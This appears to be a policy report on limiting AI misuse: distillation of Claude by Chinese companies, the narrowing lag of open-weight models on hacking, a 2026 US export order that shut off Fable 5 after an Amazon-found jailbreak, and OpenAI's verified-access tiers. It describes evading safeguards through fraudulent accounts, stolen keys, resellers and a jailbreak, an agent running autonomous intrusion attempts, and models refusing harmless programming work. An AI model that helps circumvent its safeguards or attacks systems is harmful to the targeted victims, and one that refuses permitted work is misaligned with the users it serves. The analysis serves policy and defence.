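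The country ban failed to stop some people who had not tried to get around it and did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded camera footage of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally.

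A company can also distil Claude without an account. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Banning SenseTime would not have affected that supply, and Anthropic would have had to stop the middlemen who recorded the conversations.

### Why the safeguards stay behind

Claude's classifiers and the investigators who review accounts are separate from the model, so a company that trains a new model on Claude's answers gets neither.

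A copied model could learn to refuse dangerous requests if the collected answers included enough refusals. But a company that wants a better programming model collects useful answers about programming and has little reason to keep refusals. The copy will then refuse dangerous requests only if its maker trains it to. Some makers do, but the original provider can't control whether they do.

Dangerous abilities seem to transfer more easily than safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or computer intrusion even if the answers it was trained on contain little about either. The model learns to reason better in general, which improves its performance on subjects it hardly saw in training. If this is right, a provider cannot fully protect itself by refusing every dangerous question, because a rival's model can still learn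 a good deal from answers to harmless ones. Anthropic does not say how large the effect is, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

### Zhipu gives up on Fable

One case suggests that strong safeguards can keep a particular ability from being copied. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu wanted to make it better at computer intrusion. The company's researchers turned public lists of software flaws into practice problems and set out to collect a leading American model's solutions. They first tried Fable, but Anthropic's cyber safeguards made the results so poor that Zhipu eventually gave up.

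Zhipu then collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these two models specifically because they considered their safeguards weaker.

The safeguards did protect Fable, so even a determined company can't copy every model it can reach. But they did not stop Zhipu from producing GLM-5.3, which became the best open-weight model for cyber work, according to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of that performance came from distillation. GLM-5.3 might have been even better if Zhipu had been able to train it on Fable's answers. If so, the safeguards limited the capability of a model that anyone can now download.

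Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which are not open to the general public. Withholding a model from the public may protect it better than banning individual accounts, but it also keeps the model from nearly everyone with a legitimate use for it.

### Models with no account to close

An offender doesn't need to deceive a provider to use an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that release is also permanent, so a developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can't take the model back.

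Zhuo and colleagues note that training away the model's refusals costs little. The maker also can't force users to install a correction.

Open-weight models often have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI got similar results from the open-weight models it tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but this barely slowed the testers.

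Running such a model takes resources. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so large that the company ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after announcing it in July 2026, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*. An offender with one home computer can't run a model of that size. They can use a smaller one, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems within a year. They can also rent servers or use a copy hosted by another company. That company could close their account, but many companies can host the same model, and the offender needs only one that doesn't monitor its users closely.

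### What is known about criminal use

Investigators have some evidence that offenders are moving to models they run themselves. The security company Flashpoint reports that by the first half of 2026, ready-made AI tools trained for crime were widely available to run on private machines. Users no longer had to consult the tools' developers or pay for access on criminal forums. Police and researchers also lose a source of evidence, because they can watch forums but not private servers.

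State-linked hackers use open-weight models too. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and malware. OODA Loop's brief on the story adds that the researchers couldn't always identify the model, but consider DeepSeek popular among Chinese hackers because users can customise it. The increase may have had other causes, such as new orders or more staff. Still, even if Anthropic or OpenAI had banned all these groups, the bans would not have affected the attacks made with DeepSeek.

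Unit 42 documented a Chinese-speaking hacker, based in Zhuhai, who set up AI tools from several companies and settled on DeepSeek for autonomous attacks. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the hacker towards the most permissive model.

In a session in May 2026, DeepSeek chose software flaws to exploit, looked for vulnerable systems and tried to break into them. The attempts all failed because the targets' settings happened to block that kind of attack. The hacker's confirmed successes, which included taking data from three organisations, came from manual work. Unit 42 learned about the operation because the agent accidentally published the hacker's files.

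This is good evidence of displacement but not of crime with a downloaded model. The hacker used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so DeepSeek could have closed the account. Closing it might have achieved little, because DeepSeek also publishes model files and the hacker clearly knew how to install software.

Investigators often can't tell which kind of model an offender used. Baciu's report for the security company Bitdefender, *3AM Hits European Schools*, describes a ransomware attack on a British school. When a command failed, the attacker tried again within 40 to 101 seconds, no matter how much of the command had to be rewritten. That looks more like an AI model than a person typing. But Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine and couldn't establish which model it was or whether it ran locally.

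Published cases probably understate the criminal use of open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI can describe crimes committed with their models because they have the records, but when someone runs a model at home, the only records are on the offender's own computer.

### How far behind the open models are

If open-weight models were as good as the best hosted ones, a ban would deprive an offender of almost nothing. How much a ban takes away depends on the lag between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

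Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones on a general index of AI performance. An open-weight model's lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the files in early November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

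The lag is longer for computer intrusion. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill. It was almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

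| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American model | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer intrusion | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer intrusion | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

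*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind in practice than their public scores suggest.

These figures describe the gap between the most capable models, but most offenders don't need models that capable. On the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The extortionist who hit 17 organisations and the Chinese espionage group both used Claude before then. So by mid-2026, anyone could download a model at least roughly as good at hacking as those used in the two attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, but a ban today would probably do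 little to prevent a repeat of what offenders did with AI in 2025.

The substitute is also cheaper. One long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. One hope for bans was that they would make crime more expensive, but an offender who switched between these models would save money.

### Buying time for repairs

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. During these months, defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. On this view, access bans can help even if they only delay criminals from getting a capability.

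Whether the time is long enough depends on how fast defenders work:

**months without protection = months needed for repairs − months of lag**

Suppose a new model can find flaws in software that hospitals and banks use, and defenders need nine months to repair them all. Without a ban, criminals would have all nine months to exploit the flaws. With a ban, they would have to wait for open-weight models to reach the same ability. They would then have three months if open-weight models take six months to catch up, or six months if they take three, as the general lag would suggest.

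If repairs proceed steadily, the ban achieves more than this subtraction suggests. If defenders repair one ninth of the systems each month, a third are still exposed when criminals get the model after six months, and the last of these are repaired three months later. The average exposure across all systems is half a month, compared with four and a half months if criminals had the model from the start, so the ban removes eight ninths of the exposure. With a lag of three months, it would remove five ninths.

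Both calculations assume that no criminal gets the closed model during the lag, but stolen keys make that assumption unlikely to hold. They also assume that defenders begin on the day the model comes out. If defenders get it two months before the public, they gain two more months, and only one of the nine remains uncovered. If they start late or never install the repairs, they waste the time. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to use the time to build AI agents that can attack, keep those agents inside audited test networks, and use what the agents find to train others that can only defend.

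Security fixes can make an attacker's task much easier by showing where the flaws are. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An access ban can't prevent such attacks, because the model is already public. Browser makers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

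A delay helps only against dangers that somebody can reduce in the meantime. Engineers can use the time to fix software flaws, for example. But romance scams exploit people's wish for company, and six months' notice of a more convincing chatbot wouldn't protect victims much. Health authorities could prepare for a biological attack by stockpiling treatments or improving the screening of DNA orders, but that may take years. AISI measured the lag only for cyber capabilities and warns against applying the result to other capabilities.

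### The burden on honest users

Some critics think the gap is already too small to justify the restrictions. In *The Kimi K3 Moment*, Bochinski (2026) describes using Kimi K3 alongside Claude for ordinary programming and finding no practical difference, though Claude's top model cost more than three times as much and refused whole categories of work. He concludes that limits on American models constrain only American customers, since everyone else can use an unrestricted Chinese one. He also cites a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 did better than Claude because Claude declined some of the work.

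Uren (2026) makes a similar argument about hacking in a Lawfare newsletter headed "Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot". In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users, and he agrees.

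The agencies' advice to prepare is sound, but "moot" is too strong. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Six months is a long time in this field. In April 2026 alone, AISI saw two closed models make some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, and it did not know whether open-weight models would soon repeat them. We can infer little about tasks at that level from Bochinski's experience with everyday programming.

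He is right, though, that restricting abilities open-weight models already have hinders honest users but does little to stop offenders. A customer who stays with Claude for legitimate security work has to accept its refusals, while a criminal who knows about GLM-5.2 can use that instead. The case for restricting abilities that only the newest closed models have is much stronger, since offenders can't yet download them. A provider that accounts for this lag would therefore loosen older restrictions as open-weight models catch up, unless those restrictions also serve another purpose, such as detecting offenders who haven't switched.

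### The case for open release

People have reasons to publish model files despite the risk of crime, and AISI lists several benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model privately, so that no data goes back to the developer, and adapt it to a particular task. The developer can't alter or withdraw the organisation's copy. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the files.

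Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people do with this freedom. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves using a model that works on their phones without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released it with the data and code.

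Open-weight models also benefit innocent people affected by access bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 account bans in the first half of 2026, and people in excluded countries may lose access without having done anything wrong. With an open-weight model, they don't have to depend on one company's decision, although banned criminals can also use these models to carry on.

Both sides of the argument have commercial interests. Krywko suggests that Moonshot can gain from giving Kimi K3 away, because other organisations would run it on their own computers and spread it much further than Moonshot could with its limited capacity. The article also quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who calls a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI earns most of its money from models that it doesn't give away. According to Lawfare, an Axios source described as close to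 the Trump administration claimed that leading AI companies or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. Mozilla, which has a stake in open software, says that Washington debated such a ban and decided against it.

Mozilla's examples, such as a model that diagnoses cassava leaves on a phone and a speech model for te reo Māori, don't depend on the newest abilities and aren't what worries AISI. The conflict is mostly about the largest open-weight models. They offer lower prices, privacy and independence from a few American companies, but a single release permanently ends whatever protection a ban was providing.

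## The US order barring foreign nationals from two models

Anthropic can withdraw a hosted model after release, which nobody can do with an open-weight one. In June 2026, it shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in one evening. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep every foreign national from using them, and Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. Fable 5 stayed offline for about 18 days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

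### From Amazon's discovery to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic's partners. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration approved 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denies any link to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

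Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable 5. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else to White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury secretary. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

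The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as News Times (2026) quotes it. It also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A filter that blocked most foreign users but missed some would have risked those penalties, so a complete shutdown was the safe way to comply.

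### How an export rule came to cover a hosted model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter was much broader than those because it covered nearly everyone in the world.

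The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the models' reported capabilities provide a factual basis for that concern, but it finds no precedent for addressing it with a licence requirement that applies to every foreign person regardless of country.

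The order also applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But using Fable 5 may not count as a "release", because the user only sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's file stays on the provider's computers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

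Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to reply that access amounts to release because it lets a rival distil the model. The essay answers that the rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the controlled source code from it. This is a good legal answer, but it makes the danger sound too theoretical, since Chinese companies had already trained models on millions of Claude's answers. Commerce's argument fits that kind of organised collection much better than it fits a user in Toronto who wants help with a spreadsheet.

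*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, under which some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use cyber weapons. This would justify controls on those answers, but to bar foreigners from the whole model, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground".

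### The government's case

The government's best evidence comes from Anthropic, which describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. Amazon reported a way past them, even though it stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix it or pull the model. According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort".

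Officials may also have feared that the most dangerous capabilities had already leaked. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

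Another argument for acting first and checking later is that a shutdown costs customers money but is temporary, whereas a foreign intelligence service that has found unknown flaws in American power stations can keep using them. On the afternoon of 12 June, nobody could be certain that a small hole in the safeguards wouldn't lead to a larger one. This reasoning justifies a shutdown of a few days on fairly little evidence, but it becomes weaker as test results come in.

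### What the jailbreak exposed

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which turned up a few minor ones that were already known. In later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5.

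Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The same request might still have found something new in harder code, where a stronger model has more of an advantage. But the government has published no evidence that comes close to matching Sacks's description. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of both the old and the new safeguards. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but Kessler did not say that this one was serious.

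If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did little to hinder even the people it targeted. An intelligence officer in Beijing who lost Fable 5 could have found the same flaws with a Chinese model. The shutdown could have prevented only harm that depended on abilities unique to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, such as harm from a much broader jailbreak that somebody would otherwise have found in those 18 days. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak.

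The order was also badly matched to the problem. A jailbreak works regardless of the user's nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to carry out the order exactly, American criminals would have kept access to a model that could still be jailbroken. The order probably targeted foreign nationals because Commerce's powers concern exports and it had no equally quick way to restrict Americans. The jailbreak also doesn't explain the ban on Mythos 5, whose users were vetted and already had looser safeguards. The dispute over who those users were is a better explanation.

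### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees" use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Access for these users now depended on whether the government had approved their employer, rather than on their nationality. Fable 5 stayed offline.

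Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he said that nobody needed a licence any longer, even for deemed exports. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

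A different version of these events also circulated, in which Fable 5 returned on 18 June with checks on nationality. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) published this and later corrected it, adding that both models were still offline on 22 June. Neither Lutnick's announcement nor Anthropic's attaches a nationality condition to the return. The measures that people have linked to it are these:

| Measure | When it began | Connection with the order |
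|---|---|---|
| Keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, to study jailbreaks | Before the order | None |
| A classifier that blocks Amazon's technique | Trained during the shutdown, in use from the return | Direct response |
| A programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks, on the platform HackerOne | Announced on 30 June | Announced with the return |
| Early government access to new models and their safeguards | Expanded access promised on 30 June | Announced with the return |
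| Identity or age checks for some consumer accounts | Policy in force from 8 July | None, according to Anthropic |

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming and debugging requests more often than before. The dispute over foreign nationals thus ended with a safeguard that applies to all users.

The reporting programme came with a proposed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic would put a jailbreak at the bottom if it gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have. By the company's account, Amazon's discovery would rank at or near the bottom. A scale the government had accepted in advance might have prevented the shutdown, or at least made the argument about test results. But Anthropic has an interest in how the scale treats its own products, and officials may want to act on a risk before anyone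 has measured it.

The identity checks caused the most confusion. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) says only that the company may ask users to confirm their age or identity, and the changes apply to consumer accounts, not to businesses or software developers. PPC Land (2026) reports that Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, four days before the order. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the checks were for a "small subset" of users with flagged accounts and were "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". Some of these users would have to submit a passport, which shows nationality, but the policy summary doesn't make nationality a condition of access.

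### Nationality as a stand-in for malice

The accuracy of a ban on a whole class of users depends on how well membership in that class predicts misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has 70 million foreign users and 30 million American ones, and that 15 in 100,000 of the foreigners and 5 in 100,000 of the Americans are offenders. The provider then has 10,500 foreign offenders and 1,500 American ones.

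A perfectly enforced ban on foreigners would stop seven in eight offenders, but it would also shut out almost 70 million harmless people, or about 6,700 for every offender. The hypothetical detector flagged only about ten innocent people for every offender. Nationality is a poor way to identify offenders because most users are foreign. Among all users, 12 in 100,000 are offenders, compared with 15 in 100,000 among foreign users.

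Commerce could object that it was worried about foreign military intelligence, which employs hardly any Americans, and not about ordinary crime. But that makes nationality useful mainly for clearing people. An American passport is good evidence that someone doesn't work for Russian military intelligence, but a Brazilian passport is almost no evidence that someone does. A ban on nationals of the countries named in the regulation would not have affected the Brazilian, though it would still have barred a Chinese student or a Russian dissident.

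The order wrongly excluded some people the government needed. Rozenshtein warned that export controls could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the flaw that worried officials. Security teams in allied countries lost a tool for finding weaknesses before criminals did. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The ban also harmed Americans once it became total. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

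A nationality ban would miss American offenders by design. Two people in Illinois and Florida whom Microsoft linked to the Storm-2139 network would probably have kept their access. The ban would also miss foreigners who appear to be American. The North Koreans who took remote programming jobs already had false identities, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for three weeks. If half of the 10,500 foreign offenders in the example gained access with an American's key or through a reseller, the ban would stop only 44 percent of all offenders. It would still shut out the harmless foreigners, most of whom wouldn't buy a stolen key. Chinese AI companies similarly got around Anthropic's exclusion of China with thousands of fraudulent accounts.

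Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals "don't care whether they're allowed to export something". He had just used an older Claude model to build working ransomware for a demonstration. The order left Anthropic's older models available to everyone.

### What a precise order would have required

To exclude only foreigners, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's legal status before the order arrived. An internet address gives at best a location, so filtering by address would have admitted a French tourist in New York and excluded an American in Paris. Checking passports wouldn't have been enough either, because the regulations don't count lawful residents of the United States as foreign persons. A Canadian engineer settled in Seattle could legally have kept using Fable 5, so Anthropic would have had to check immigration papers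 as well.

Foreign nationals are easier to bar from consumer accounts than from business ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many people reach a model indirectly, through an employer's internal tools, another company's product or an automated agent. Anthropic may have one business customer on record while hundreds of that customer's employees use the model. Anthropic would have to rely on each business to check its staff and contractors, keep foreign nationals away from any tool that sends requests to the restricted model, and repeat this whenever a supplier changed models.

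Building identity checks on that scale takes far longer than 90 minutes, and the checks would reduce privacy and wrongly exclude some people. Without them, Anthropic could either break the order or cut off everyone. The list that Lutnick approved on 26 June avoided much of the problem, because each approved organisation already knew who worked for it. But a list of approved employers leaves out nearly all of the public, so it could restore access to Mythos 5 but not to Fable 5.

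## OpenAI's verified access for security work

The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 by approving organisations, whose staff could then use it. OpenAI had started a similar scheme for security professionals in February 2026, without a government order. Under this kind of trusted access, the provider withholds a capability from everyone except people it has checked. This keeps the capability even from offenders the provider has never noticed, whereas an account ban removes access only after the provider finds a reason to.

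### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says the scheme was needed because security requests are ambiguous and restrictions on them had hindered honest professionals. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to repair the code or to attack a system that runs it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable at hacking. By default, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. Users could avoid some of this by proving who they were through Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to defenders.

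According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company began expanding the scheme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered some of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer requests and to check compiled programs for malware without their source code.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 had the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, intended for testing systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. It was meant to refuse less often than GPT-5.5, but not to be much better at hacking.

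In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had also trained to be more skilled at some tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that days earlier the company had delayed its Astra model, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. By late November, OpenAI offered the following:

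| Access | Who can apply | Which models refuse less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Older general models, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | The same models, newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

Independent researchers can normally apply only for Blue, which no longer reduces refusals on the GPT-6.2 models. In April, OpenAI wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It now makes roughly that decision for its newest models, although it has a reason to be more careful as they improve.

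### One request, several answers

OpenAI illustrated the May levels with two requests. The first was for a working attack on a published flaw in a widely used web toolkit. Standard GPT-5.5 blocked it or offered something safer, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. With trusted access, the model wrote the attack and a test server to try it on. The second request was to try the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool for attacking the site and tested it locally.

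OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how each tier responded to the same request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and reads the login data saved in a browser. The standard model refused, with or without Daybreak Blue. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

Neither the live-website request nor this one includes evidence that the owner has agreed. A professional tester might use the browser tool to show a client what a thief could take, but a thief could use it to collect the login sessions that resellers trade. The model rarely refuses such requests at the top tier, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI has approved the right people.

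OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, including ones about bypassing logins and gaining extra privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 percent of them, and 2.0 percent under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent, up from 57.3 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Blue removes the classifiers around the model, but the model is still trained to refuse these requests. Wrongly approving someone for Red is much more serious than wrongly approving them for Blue, which gives them help with routine security work but very little with these advanced techniques, at least when they ask directly.

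### What OpenAI checks and what it forbids

An applicant may have to describe their organisation, its security skills, the work they want help with and the account they will use, and supply information to verify their identity. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. A contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI's guide doesn't include a rejection rate, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how strict the check is.

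The rules forbid stealing data, deploying malware and testing systems without permission. Users also can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI enforces these rules partly through legal attestations and monitoring, because it usually can't tell from a request who owns the target. To monitor users, OpenAI has to see what they do, and in April it warned that customers whose data it doesn't retain might face limits on the more permissive models.

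Because a thief could take over an approved user's account, OpenAI has also tightened account security. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger login protection, while organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in system resists phishing. From September, every individual in Daybreak needed a hardware security key, a physical device that proves the user's identity at login. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must come from approved internet addresses.

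These measures target the weaknesses that the trade in stolen access exploits. A hardware key stops someone who has only a password, but not someone who copies a session after the owner has logged in. The address list should stop most people who steal an API key and use it elsewhere. It wouldn't stop intruders who send requests from inside the customer's network, as the ShinyHunters affiliates might have been able to do.

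### Anthropic's smaller circle

Anthropic began with a much shorter list, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 through Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws in their own software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

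OpenAI took applications from individuals and tried to automate the checks, whereas Anthropic picked organisations by how much damage an attack on them would do. Anthropic's method keeps the number of users small and concentrates the help where it protects the most people. OpenAI's method reaches freelance researchers, who may find flaws that large companies missed.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to release such a model to everyone and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had accepted that Fable 5 would block a great deal of harmless work, as it did in biology, rather than wait for precise safeguards.

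The two companies' schemes have since become more alike. Anthropic now lets security teams apply to a Cyber Verification Program, and it also has a programme for biologists. The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is still open only to vetted organisations.

### How tightly to restrict a capability

How much a developer should restrict a capability depends on how much harm it could do. If it adds little to what downloadable models offer, the developer can open it to everyone and concentrate on getting defenders to use it, since many lack the staff or money to start. This spreads the benefits quickly but with little oversight of the users. For a riskier capability, the developer can create tiers like OpenAI's, which reach more defenders than a short list of approved users would, but require a lot of administration and cause some delay for honest applicants.

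If a system would give a small gang the abilities of a national intelligence service, the developer may admit only a few users, or run the system itself and sell the results. These restrictions minimize opportunities for misuse, but they leave most defenders unprepared if somebody steals the model or builds an equivalent one.

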